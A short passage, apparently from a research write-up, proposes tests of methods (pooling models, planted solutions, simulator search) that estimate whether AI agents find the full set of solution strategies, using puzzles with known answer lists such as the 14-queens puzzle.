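Similar tests would work for the other methods. For pooling, an evaluator could measure what share of a known list several models produce together, and how much one person adds. For planted solutions, the evaluator could plant each listed solution in turn to see whether agents more often ignore those that differ from their default. For simulator search, the evaluator could run progressively longer searches on a task with a known list to see how quickly the missing strategies appear.

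In puzzles with only a few solutions, a small error in the estimated number can be a large share of the total. A test should therefore also include puzzles with many solutions, such as the 14-queens puzzle. If a method missed most of the strategies in these tasks, evaluators would have little reason to trust it in open-ended work. Good results would be weaker evidence that the method works there, because a model's answers may be distributed quite differently when the task is to repair a program or diagnose a patient.
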